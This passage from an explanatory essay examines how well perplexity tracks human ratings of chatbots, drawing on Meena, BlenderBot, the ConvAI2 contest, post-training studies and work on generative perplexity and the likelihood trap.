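The same year, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, described BlenderBot and criticised Google's evaluation. Google had not released the Meena network, the prepared prompts or the wording of the rating questions, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment. They could only compare their own chatbots with Meena's published conversations, from which Google had removed some toxic ones.

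They also objected that the people who talked to Meena were employees who knew which chatbot they were using, since some greeted it with "Hi Meena!" Adiwardana and colleagues say instead that crowd workers talked to Meena, and that company volunteers talked only to Mitsuku, XiaoIce and each other. But they agree that raters knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot.

Raters who knew they were talking to Google's new chatbot might have scored it generously, which would inflate its lead over Cleverbot and the others. Favouritism is less likely to explain the correlation with perplexity, because raters would have had to know which version of Meena they were talking to and which versions had lower perplexity. Neither paper suggests that they did.

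Roller and colleagues also found their own counterexample. They trained networks with 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, using the same vocabulary for both. The larger network had a lower perplexity on Reddit comments (12.2 against 13.3) and, after fine-tuning, a lower average perplexity on four sets of conversations (8.59 against 8.98). But raters found the smaller one more engaging. It won 75% of its comparisons with Meena, against 67% for the larger one, and beat the larger one 56% to 44% when raters compared the two directly.

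This result is suggestive but not decisive. With fewer than about 270 comparisons, a 56% share could be due to chance. When raters judged which chatbot sounded more human, the two did about equally well against Meena, at 65% and 66%. Engagingness is also a different measure from SSA, so it could fail to track perplexity here even if Google's correlation is sound. Still, the case shows that a moderate drop in perplexity, achieved with a network more than three times as large, does not necessarily make a chatbot more appealing to talk to.

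### Ranking systems and judging single replies

All of Google's R² values are system-level, since they are computed from averages for whole versions of the chatbot. A metric can predict these averages perfectly and still be poor at predicting the ratings of individual responses.

Suppose five models each answer four prompts. A metric scores every reply from 0 to 10, and a person rates it on the same scale. Each cell in the table gives the metric's score first and the person's rating second.

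| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 5 | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| B | 6 / 6 | 6 / 2 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| C | 7 / 7 | 7 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| D | 8 / 8 | 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 |
| E | 9 / 9 | 9 / 5 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 7 |

The system-level correlation, computed from each model's averages, is 1. Within any single model, though, the metric's scores are unrelated to the ratings. Model A's two replies with a metric score of 5 got ratings of 5 and 1 from the person, and so did its two replies with a metric score of 1. Across all 20 replies the correlation is 0.33, and it is above zero only because the better models score higher on both measures.

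The averages are enough for choosing which model to release. A developer who wants to block bad replies before users see them, or to pick good replies for post-training, needs a metric that works on individual replies. This one would do no better than chance at separating good replies from bad ones produced by the same model.

Perplexity, as Google used it, has no response-level version because it does not score the replies the chatbot writes. The 2016 study of BLEU compared scores with ratings reply by reply, and this difference in level also explains part of the contrast that surprised Google's team. Testing both metrics at the same level would be a fairer comparison.

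*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. Native speakers wrote questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not elsewhere. Several language models answered them, and two people judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers compared these judgements with automatic scores, including chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that an answer shares with the reference answer. They also tried an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether each answer was correct.

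| Metric, on text questions | Correlation across models | Correlation across single answers |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Libovický and colleagues write that word-overlap metrics exceed 0.85 across models, but in their rank correlations for correctness only chrF does, and BLEU reaches 0.73. The two columns also use different statistics, so the size of the gap is approximate. The overlap metrics probably did well because most answers are short and contain names, which leave little room for rewording. On questions about pictures, chrF's correlation fell to 0.55 across models and 0.41 across single answers.

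Averages are easier to get right than individual ratings because errors in opposite directions can largely cancel. On text questions, the LLM judge wrongly accepted about 5% of the answers and wrongly rejected about 4%. It disagreed with the human judges on about one answer in eleven, but it marked about 34% of answers correct, close to their figure of about 33%. It also erred on largely the same questions for every model, so its errors moved the models' scores in similar ways and changed their ranking little.

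Errors do not cancel like this when a metric rewards long answers and one model writes longer answers than the others. System-level correlations over a few models are also unstable. With five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9. A random metric would rank three models correctly one time in 6, and five models one time in 120.

### Later tests of the link

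No published study up to 2026 appears to have repeated Google's design, with many versions of one chatbot, a fixed decoding rule and SSA ratings. Some later papers only cite the result. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022), a survey, presents the correlation as established. *AfriWOZ* (2022), which built chatbots for African languages, cites it alongside Roller and colleagues' reservation, but its main human evaluation covered only the model with the best perplexity, so it could not test the link. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) compares preferences with the perplexity of text that models generate, a different quantity from the one Google measured.

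Two studies from 2021 found, as Google had, that models with lower perplexity got better human ratings. In *Småprat*, Adewumi, Brännvall and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned DialoGPT on three kinds of Swedish conversation and had seven people rate the replies. The model trained on a parenting forum had a perplexity of 7.1, and raters found 57% of its replies human-like. The model trained on transcripts of spoken conversation had a perplexity of 24.0 and a rating of 46%, and the one trained on Reddit had 51.7 and 20%. But each model's perplexity was measured on its own test set, and forum posts may be easier to predict than transcribed speech. The raters also saw different prompts for each model. Even without these problems, a matching order among only three models would be weak evidence.

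In *Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots*, Gerhard-Young, Anantha and colleagues (2021) compared two sizes of BlenderBot with two versions of LED, a smaller chatbot for talking about films and music. They measured SSA on their own set of film conversations. The table shows the perplexities on those conversations and on a second set, in which people discussed topics from Wikipedia.

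| Chatbot | Perplexity, films | Perplexity, Wikipedia topics | SSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 15.62 | 11.23 | 86.56 |
| LED, 276 million | 16.44 | 9.75 | 86.17 |
| LED, 186 million | 18.49 | 10.27 | 83.70 |
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 33.51 | 17.71 | 77.85 |

The perplexity ranking of the four chatbots depends on the test text. On the film conversations, it matches the SSA ranking. On the Wikipedia conversations, the best-rated chatbot drops to third.

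All four chatbots in this study also scored higher on specificity than on sensibleness, which is impossible under Google's rules because a reply that makes no sense can't count as specific. The two sizes of BlenderBot use different vocabularies, so their perplexities are not strictly comparable. Gerhard-Young and colleagues nevertheless relied on perplexity because of Google's correlation, which they described as holding across "numerous state-of-the-art chatbots", although Google had found it across versions of a single chatbot.

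The closest later test, reported in *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems* (2021), gave a mixed result. Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues trained Japanese chatbots in four sizes, from 0.35 to 1.6 billion parameters, with one shared vocabulary, and fine-tuned each size on five sets of conversations. Then 32 crowd workers each held one conversation with each system they were testing and rated it from 0 to 10 on 13 qualities, such as naturalness, consistency and whether they wanted to talk to it again.

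Larger networks had lower perplexity with all five fine-tuning sets, but ratings rose significantly with size for only two. With only four sizes and 32 raters, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in the other three. Sugiyama and colleagues concluded that simple perplexity can't measure some of the things that strongly affect people's impressions in long conversations.

Their comparisons between fine-tuning sets are harder to explain by a lack of data. In one set, people talked at length about their favourite things, in another they played invented characters, and the third consisted of short, empathetic exchanges. On a test set that mixed all three, the models fine-tuned on invented characters had the lowest perplexity at every size. But raters gave that kind of chatbot the lowest average rating, 4.91, and the one fine-tuned on favourite things the highest, 6.27.

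Lower perplexity again went with worse ratings when the team gave the models extra information, such as a character's profile or a description of the situation. The information lowered perplexity at every model size because it helps predict what the person in the test conversation said. For the largest model, perplexity on the empathetic exchanges fell from 16.2 to 13.1. In live conversation, however, the chatbots with extra information kept repeating themselves almost word for word. The average rating fell from 5.06 to 3.20 for the empathetic chatbot and from 4.91 to 3.38 for the one with an invented character.

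## Decoding, retrieval and fine-tuning: quality changes that perplexity misses

Perplexity measures the probabilities a network assigns to text, while raters judge the replies of a complete chatbot. Those replies also depend on the decoding rule, any text the program looks up before it answers, and any filter that discards bad candidates. Post-training changes the network itself, but it rewards good answers rather than typical human ones, so perplexity on human text usually gets worse.

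### Better decoding with the same network

Google's correlation between perplexity and SSA held for a single decoding rule, which returned the most probable of 20 candidate replies. Adiwardana and colleagues also looked for a better rule, using their best network, whose perplexity was 10.2. With only one candidate, SSA on the prepared prompts was about 10 points lower than with 20. With 400, the replies made sense less often than with 20 and were barely more specific, likely because the most probable replies overall are often poor.

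The team then limited sampling to the 40 most probable tokens at each step (top-k sampling) and raised the temperature from 0.88 to 1. SSA rose from 72% to 74%, both on the prepared prompts and in live conversation. The limit helps because Meena's vocabulary has 8,000 tokens, and the probabilities of the thousands of unlikely ones add up. If the tokens that would spoil a reply have a combined probability of 2% at each step, a 20-token reply has about a one in three chance of containing at least one.

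The largest gain came from a rule against repetition. In about a third of the live conversations, Meena began to repeat itself toward the end. In one, it kept saying it would love to go to Japan. The rule discards any candidate reply that shares a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. SSA in live conversation rose from 74% to 79%. The final version, which scored 79%, also had a filter for offensive replies, which may account for a little of the gain.

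Together the changes raised the best network's score from 72% to 79%, halfway to the 86% that people scored, while perplexity stayed at 10.2. This 7-point gain is much larger than the variation between repeat evaluations.

Perplexity could not have revealed the repetition, because the test conversations are between people. The network is never tested on a conversation that contains its own earlier replies, so a tendency to copy them does not raise the network's perplexity.

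Adiwardana and colleagues still give perplexity much of the credit. They argue that a network with low perplexity can sample at a high temperature and produce varied replies that make sense, so a simple decoding rule is enough. They also found that versions with higher perplexity contradicted themselves more often, for example by saying they liked pizza and then that they didn't. Decoding can only choose among replies the network already makes reasonably probable, so it can add to what training achieved but can't replace it.

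### BlenderBot's minimum reply length

Roller and colleagues at Facebook found a larger effect from an even simpler change, setting a minimum reply length. Beam search tends to produce short replies, and replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot averaged 9.5 tokens, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other. Raters compared self-chats generated with and without the minimum and judged which were more engaging, with about 140 comparisons for each setting.

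A minimum reply length of 5 tokens made no clear difference (52% to 48%). With a minimum of 10 tokens, the longer replies won 68% of the comparisons, and with 20 tokens they won 83%. A minimum of 40 tokens brought no further gain. Perplexity stayed the same throughout because the network did not change.

The effect also appeared in conversations with people. The table gives each version's average perplexity on the four sets of conversations used for fine-tuning, and the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred it to Meena. Every version except the second has a minimum reply length of 20 tokens.

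| Version of BlenderBot | Perplexity | More engaging than Meena (%) | More human than Meena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 13.71 | 53 | 56 |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 8.98 | 50 | 46 |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned | 8.98 | 75 | 65 |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, with retrieved replies | 9.78 | 70 | 65 |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned | 8.59 | 67 | 66 |

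The second and third rows describe the same network, with the same perplexity, but their engagingness scores are 25 points apart. The last row has the lowest perplexity in the table but ranks only third on engagingness. It describes the larger network, which also lost the direct comparison with the smaller one.

The longer replies may not have been better, because raters who compare two conversations may simply reward the one with more text. People also wrote longer messages when the chatbot did, averaging 16.3 tokens against 11.3, which is one sign that the improvement was real, although they may only have been matching its length. The size of the gain also depends on the rating method, since Smith and colleagues found a much smaller one when raters judged one chatbot at a time.

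Perplexity computed after decoding would cover the whole system, but it would be infinite for nearly every finished chatbot. Decoding rules make many human replies impossible, and a single probability of zero makes perplexity infinite. Beam search always returns the same reply to the same conversation, so every other reply has a probability of zero. Top-k sampling with k set to 40 gives zero to any token outside the 40 most likely, and a minimum length of 20 tokens gives zero to "Sounds good to me". Developers therefore have to compute perplexity from the network's own probabilities, before the decoding rule applies.

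### Adding a retrieved reply

Roller and colleagues also tried to make BlenderBot's language livelier with a method called retrieve and refine. A separate model picks a suitable reply from a large collection of human-written replies. The program adds this reply to the network's input before the network generates its own.

Retrieval raised perplexity from 13.76 to 14.16 for the 90-million-parameter network and from 8.98 to 9.78 for the 2.7-billion-parameter one. The training method probably explains this. A network trained on retrieved replies tends to ignore them, because they often have little to do with what the person said next. The team therefore sometimes replaced the retrieved reply in the training data with the person's actual reply, which trains the network to use the text it receives. In the test conversations, the retrieved reply is usually a different reasonable thing to say, so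 using it lowers the probability the network assigns to what the person did say.

The ratings were mixed. Without a minimum reply length, people who compared conversations between the small chatbot and human partners clearly preferred the version with retrieval, despite its higher perplexity. With the minimum length, the preference shrank to 56% against 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the comparisons with Meena, the larger network was rated equally humanlike with and without retrieval, but slightly less engaging with it. So retrieval mostly helped when the network's own replies were too short. Roller and colleagues also mention earlier experiments by Jason Weston and colleagues in which retrieval raised perplexity slightly and improved human ratings. They concluded that automatic scores alone couldn't determine whether retrieval was worthwhile.

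Perplexity pointed in the wrong direction in some of these comparisons and the right direction in others, depending on the decoding rule, which doesn't affect perplexity.

### The 2018 chatbot contest

A public contest had already produced a well-known mismatch between automatic scores and ratings. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes how 23 teams built chatbots that could play an assigned character and get to know a stranger. The organisers computed three automatic scores on hidden test conversations: perplexity, Hits@1 and F1. Hits@1 was the percentage of cases in which a model picked the person's actual reply out of 20 candidates. F1 combined the share of words in the model's reply that also occur in the person's reply with the share of words in the person's reply that occur in the model's.

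Six of the top seven teams went on to the human evaluation. Crowd workers had a short conversation with each chatbot and rated how much they enjoyed it on a scale of 1 to 4, with 100 ratings per chatbot. A dash means the organisers list no score.

| Team | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.3 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
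| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |

Hugging Face had the best score on every automatic metric, and its perplexity was far below the next best score of 29.0. But Lost in Conversation won the contest. People who took the chatbots' role were rated 3.48.

To find out why, the organisers compared the two chatbots' conversations. Hugging Face's chatbot repeated itself less than the winner and gave more varied replies. Two judges who didn't know which chatbot was which still preferred the winner, and they often noted that the other one asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, Hugging Face's chatbot began a reply with a question word such as "what" or "where" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. Dinan and colleagues call their explanation tentative because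 they did not test a version that asked fewer questions.

The habit may have come from the network or from the decoding. In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) explain that Hugging Face's program ranked candidate replies by combining each one's probability with a score for how well it fitted the conversation. Giving the second score more weight made the replies less varied. Neither paper tests whether a different ranking would have produced fewer questions. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that the low perplexity came partly from the test data, because the conversations open with similar greetings and people often copied phrases from their character descriptions.

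The contest is weaker evidence against perplexity than it first appears, because the organisers list no perplexity for the winner, Lost in Conversation. Its network generates text, so it could have had one, but the published results don't show whether it would have been higher or lower than 16.3. Among the four finalists with a listed perplexity, the ranking by perplexity nearly matches the ranking by engagingness. Only Mohd Shadab Alam and Happy Minions swap places, and their perplexities are less than one point apart. The metrics that clearly failed to track engagingness are Hits@1, on which the winner scored 17.1 against 80.7, and F1.

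F1 could also be gamed. The organisers found that a chatbot that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would score 19.6, higher than every entrant, including Hugging Face at 19.5. The reply is nonsense, but its words are so common that many of them also occur in the person's actual reply. This would not work on perplexity, because a network that put nearly all its probability on that one string would give almost none to real replies, and its perplexity would be very high.

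Dinan and colleagues still wanted to keep the automatic scores, because an untrained network does badly on all of them, training on any of them improves human ratings, and the organisers could not have afforded human ratings for all 23 entrants. But when the organisers screened the entrants, they ranked each team by its best position on any one metric, and Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, came sixth. Taking only the top five into the human evaluation would have eliminated it.

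### Fine-tuning that raises perplexity and quality together

Fine-tuning a model into an assistant can worsen its perplexity while improving its answers, even within a single training run. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained network with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. As training went on, they measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

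Perplexity on these answers rose as fine-tuning continued, which developers normally take as a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop. But the model's own answers kept getting better, so the team ignored perplexity and manually chose which version to keep, using 50 prompts they had set aside. They chose versions from between the 5th and 10th of 15 passes through the training data.

The evidence on quality needs some care because it comes from ChatGPT, which rated each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The researchers first noticed the pattern by reading the answers themselves, then used ChatGPT to measure it. Still, an automatic grader might reward the tidy, uniform assistant style of the fine-tuning examples, whether or not people would find the answers more useful. Zhou and colleagues did check a language model against human raters, but the model was GPT-4 and the task was choosing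 the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time.

People judged the final version's answer to be as good as GPT-4's or better for 43% of the prompts, and as good as or better than the answer from OpenAI's older DaVinci003 for 65%. A model chosen without regard to perplexity can therefore please people, but the version with the lowest perplexity might have done just as well or better, since people compared only the final version with the other assistants.

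### Why post-training breaks the link

Next-token training on human conversation teaches a model to match the probabilities of what people say. This lowers D, the part of the model's surprise that comes from its departures from human frequencies. Post-training instead rewards answers that are correct, polite, complete and consistent in style, and people's messages often have none of these qualities. As a model gets better at producing such answers, it can move further from human frequencies, which raises D.

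A small example shows how far perplexity can rise while quality improves. Suppose that people begin their answers to a certain question in five ways, equally often. A network that matches them gives each beginning a probability of 0.2, and its perplexity on this choice is 5. Post-training then raises the probability of the most helpful beginning to 0.96 and leaves 0.01 for each of the other four. The average surprise over what people write is now

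$$\frac{-\ln 0.96 - 4\ln 0.01}{5} \approx 3.69$$

and the perplexity is exp(3.69), or about 40. It has gone up eightfold. But 96% of the model's answers now begin in the most helpful way, compared with 20% before, and raters should like them better.

Measurements on real models show much the same pattern. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training. It measured each model's perplexity on 1,024 human-written comments from Reddit conversations and on replies the model itself had generated. The second measurement shows how predictable a model's own output is to that model.

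| Model | Perplexity on human comments, before | After | Score on its own replies, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

Before post-training, the four models have similar perplexities, between 10.7 and 13.3. Afterwards they range from 13.4 to 86.0. Most of the difference between the finished models therefore comes from how they were post-trained, and a developer who ranked them by perplexity would learn little about how well they answer questions. The models also became much more certain of their own replies, and the replies became less varied. Kang and colleagues had each model write eight replies to every comment thread and estimated how many were distinct in meaning. For Qwen3 14B the estimate fell from 6.3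 to 3.3.

Part of the rise in perplexity may come from the set-up. The pretrained models received the conversation as plain text to continue, while the post-trained ones were told to act as the Reddit user. The size of the rise also depends on the text. On messages that real users had sent to chatbots, Qwen3 14B's perplexity went from 3.8 to 6.4 in one collection and from 3.4 to 11.7 in another. Kang and colleagues were studying how well models imitate people, so they did not ask anyone whether the post-trained models were better assistants. The claim that quality rises along with perplexity rests on other studies, such as *LIMA*.

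The effect also appears outside conversation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and tested how well models predicted each participant's response. They scored the predictions by average surprise, as perplexity does. In almost every comparison, the post-trained model did worse than the pretrained network it came from, whether it was post-trained to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The average difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it grew with each generation of the Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

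The five-beginnings example suggests that post-training makes a model more certain of a choice that people also favour, but post-training must also change which response the model favours. Binz and colleagues found that models guessed people's responses correctly less often after post-training. If post-training had only made the models more certain, their most probable response would have stayed the same and their accuracy would not have fallen. This fits the aim of reasoning training, which rewards the correct answer even where most people make a mistake.

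The cause is the aim of the training, not that it follows pretraining. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, and found that it predicted responses in new experiments better. BlenderBot is similar. Fine-tuning it on conversations between people lowered its perplexity from 13.71 to 8.98 and raised the share of engagingness comparisons it won against Meena from 53% to 75%.

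Assistant training is hard to undo. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained to play the user's side of a conversation, which developers can use to test chatbots. The models that started from a pretrained network reached lower perplexity on real users' messages than those that started from an assistant. They were also closer in style to real users and better at ending a conversation when a person would.

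Raters can't easily notice what a model loses in post-training, because they usually see one reply at a time. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk to a person and a GPT model and decide which was the person. In one condition the judges chose the model 70% of the time. Kang and colleagues point out that a model can win such a test by always giving the reply that seems most human. Real people vary, and some of what they say seems less human than that reply. A model that gave only that reply would get excellent ratings for humanness and have a terrible perplexity, and both scores would be accurate.

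### What perplexity is still good for

Developers who defend perplexity can accept all of this and still argue that perplexity is useful in pretraining. Binz and colleagues found that each generation of pretrained Qwen networks predicted people better than the last, even as the gap between the pretrained and post-trained versions widened. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a style for presenting it. If so, perplexity before post-training measures much of what will make the finished assistant good, and 1,000 fine-tuning examples are enough to bring out those qualities.

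This is plausible but not well tested. To test it directly, researchers would give several pretrained networks with different perplexities the same post-training and have people rate the results. A comparison of BlenderBot's two larger networks comes close to this, and the one with lower perplexity tied on humanness and scored lower on engagingness. But their perplexities differ by about 8%, and two networks are too few to establish a trend.

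Even in pretraining, perplexity should only be compared between models trained on the same kind of text. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes models pretrained only on instructions paired with answers. The researchers chose not to report perplexity and accept that standard pretraining would probably beat them on it. Their models are trained from the start to give good answers, so perplexity on ordinary documents would penalise them on a task they were not trained for.

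Perplexity can also be useful early in fine-tuning, when the differences between models are still too small for judges to detect. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers sorted training examples into three groups by several quality measures and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on each group. Perplexity on held-out data generally separated the groups, with margins of error too small to see on a graph, while scores from an LLM judge overlapped heavily. But a precise score is only useful if it ranks the right group first, and there is little evidence that perplexity does. For one quality measure, the group with the lowest perplexity also tended to get higher scores from the judge. For others, the supposedly best group didn't have the lowest perplexity on every dataset.

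Style can distort perplexity. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) studies the related problem of choosing the best of several ways to produce training answers. One approach is to prefer the answers to which the model gives the highest probability. The researchers found that this often failed, because a model gives higher probabilities to answers in a familiar style, whatever their content.

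A second defence is that many of the counterexamples measure engagingness, while Google's claim was about sensibleness and specificity. This is a good answer to the 2018 contest, where raters scored how much they had enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that keeps asking questions can make sense every time and still be tiring. The defence also answers part of the BlenderBot evidence, where humanness and engagingness moved in opposite directions. Roller and colleagues trained one version to avoid phrases that the standard version overused, such as "do you have", which it produced 110 times in 100 conversations, compared with 6 for people. The new version beat Meena more often than the standard version did on humanness (70% versus 65%), but less often on engagingness (64% versus 75%).

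The defence fails for Meena because Google used SSA to measure the gains from top-k sampling, choosing among 20 candidates and the rule against repetition. SSA was the same rating that had followed perplexity closely while the decoding rule stayed fixed.

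## The probability of a reply and its quality

Perplexity on human replies doesn't depend on the decoding rule, because the calculation doesn't use the chatbot's own replies. To score those replies automatically, developers often calculate how much probability a language model, usually not the chatbot itself, gives to each token the chatbot wrote. Researchers generally call this result perplexity too, and report it as a measure of fluency or text quality.

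### Two measures with one name

Ordinary perplexity measures how well the model under test predicts text that people wrote, while generative perplexity measures how well a fixed scoring model predicts text that the system under test wrote.

In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to give less harmful replies, then used perplexity to check whether its writing had suffered. On one set of prompts, its replies had a perplexity of 2.23 under GPT-3, compared with 2.41 for the original model's. They concluded that the training had preserved text quality, and they describe this check as common practice.

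That conclusion needs more than the score can give. As the Meena experiment showed, the total surprise on human replies is H + D, where H is the uncertainty in what people say and D comes from the model's mistakes about it. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* splits the reversed measure in the same way. For replies of N tokens,

$$N \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = H_{\text{chatbot}} + D_{\text{scorer}}$$

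The first term is the uncertainty in what the chatbot says, and the second is the extra surprise from differences between the chatbot's frequencies and the scoring model's probabilities. Every model tested on the same human replies has the same H, so only D can change perplexity. But the chatbot's own uncertainty falls whenever its replies become less varied, which lowers generative perplexity.

Suppose the scoring model gives the one-token replies "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A chatbot that gives the three replies in these proportions has a generative perplexity of 2.8. A chatbot that always answers "yes" scores 2, which counts as better. A system that always produces the scoring model's most probable text gets the lowest score. So the drop from 2.41 to 2.23 could mean that the assistant wrote a little better, or that its replies had become more alike.

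### The ocean replies

The replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" show what very probable text looks like in conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues printed a score for each reply, based on the log-probability that the Meena network gave it. All ten replies from beam search scored higher (−1.70 to −3.31) than any of the ten sampled replies (−12.98 to −17.90).

The highest-scoring reply was "Why don't you like the ocean?", which returns the question without answering it. The sampled reply about moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology scored −14.03, while the bland sampled reply "It's pretty and soothing" scored −17.19. Among the sampled replies, richer ones didn't consistently score higher or lower.

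Only the order of these scores is safe to use. Adiwardana and colleagues describe them as log-probabilities per token, but a network with a perplexity of 10.2 averages about −2.3 per token on what people write, and its own samples should not be near −13. The scores also come from a single question, which the researchers picked as an illustration.

Probability still carries some information about quality. Choosing the most probable of 20 candidates improved Meena's replies, but choosing among 400 made them worse again, which suggests that a preference for probable text helps only when it is mild.

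### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues measured this pattern directly in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 the first 20 words of an article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They chose 100 of these continuations, covering a wide range of probabilities, and 146 crowd workers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

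Average quality rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. Over 30 tokens, the length assumed for the perplexities in the table, −58 is about −1.9 per token, or a perplexity of 7. Zhang and colleagues call this fall the likelihood trap and illustrate it with continuations of a one-sentence complaint that a company has changed its phone menu.

| Log-probability | Perplexity | What GPT-2 wrote |
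|---|---|---|
| −229 | about 2,000 | Fragments of names and words that make no sense |
| −86 | 18 | A reasonable continuation of the complaint |
| −23 | 2 | The opening sentence again, almost word for word |

They did not investigate why repetition gets such high probabilities, though they mention earlier suggestions that the cause lies in the models or in faulty training data.

Plain sampling seldom produces text so probable that its quality falls. For one prompt, 99.5% of GPT-2's samples were less probable than the point where quality peaked. Beam search is more likely to produce such text because it looks for the most probable output. But the right cutoff depends on the prompt, and for some prompts nearly half of the samples had a log probability above −58.

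Zhang and colleagues also used their finding to build a decoding rule, which favoured probable text but discarded anything above the peak. Raters liked its output less than that of any other rule in the study, including plain top-k sampling. In another test, they paired texts with the same total probability, and raters clearly preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those sampled directly from the network. Equally probable texts can therefore differ in quality, depending on how the program sampled them.

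The texts were continuations of web articles, not replies in a conversation, so the figure of −58 does not apply to chatbots. The ratings were also noisy. When five raters judged the same pairs of texts in a follow-up, they agreed with a kappa of only about 0.20, and each point on the quality curve averages the ratings of just five continuations. The curve's rise and fall is more reliable than the position of its peak, because a later study found the same shape in ratings of stories.

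### Text that is as surprising as expected

That study, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offers an explanation. The surprise of a whole text y under a model q is −ln q(y). The model's entropy, H(q), is the average surprise of the texts it would produce by plain sampling. According to their expected-information hypothesis, text that seems human has a surprise close to the entropy:

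$$H(q) - \varepsilon \;\le\; -\ln q(y) \;\le\; H(q) + \varepsilon$$

The margin ε is small. Strictly, the hypothesis is about the entropy of human language, and a good model's entropy is an estimate of it. Meister and colleagues reason that people use language to convey information, so text with too little of it is boring and text with too much is hard to follow.

They illustrate the idea with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and you flip it 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But you would not expect to see it, because only one sequence is all heads and an enormous number are mixed. The surprise of 100 heads is 51.1, while the average is 67.3 with a standard deviation of about 2, so all heads is far too predictable to be a typical result. Similarly, a reply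 made of the most likely choice at every step is not a typical reply.

The hypothesis also explains why the cutoff changed with the prompt. A very predictable reply is fine for a question with one obvious answer, which has low entropy, but would be suspicious for an open question, which has high entropy.

To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues had one network write stories and another write news summaries, using several decoding rules. For each task and rule, five people rated each of 200 texts on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt or article from 100 samples. The best-rated stories clustered around the entropy, and the worst-rated ones were mostly much more predictable. Across all the rules, texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had a significantly higher average rating than other texts.

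The human-written texts also had a surprise near the entropy, but this is weaker evidence because training already pushes a model's probabilities toward those of human text. The study also tested only half of the hypothesis properly. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had a surprise above the interval, since nearly all the decoding rules favour probable tokens.

If the hypothesis is right, developers should compare a chatbot's generative perplexity with that of human text instead of minimizing it. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) trained models to rewrite AI-generated text in a human style and scored the results with GPT-2. Human text had a perplexity of 23.7. Two of the models came close, at 26.7 and 27.2, but a third, Mistral-7B, had 9.0. The paper concluded that Mistral-7B's output was too smooth to pass for human writing, although the usual reading of perplexity would rank it as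 the most fluent, ahead of the human text.

A text can have the expected surprise and be nonsense. Sixty heads followed by forty tails has exactly the expected surprise, 67.3, but doesn't look like a series of random tosses. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* gives a similar example in text, a program that repeatedly writes the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Under GPT-2, its output had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text. Having the expected surprise is therefore at most a necessary condition for good text, and Meister and colleagues describe it the same way for text that seems human.

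### What raters miss and perplexity catches

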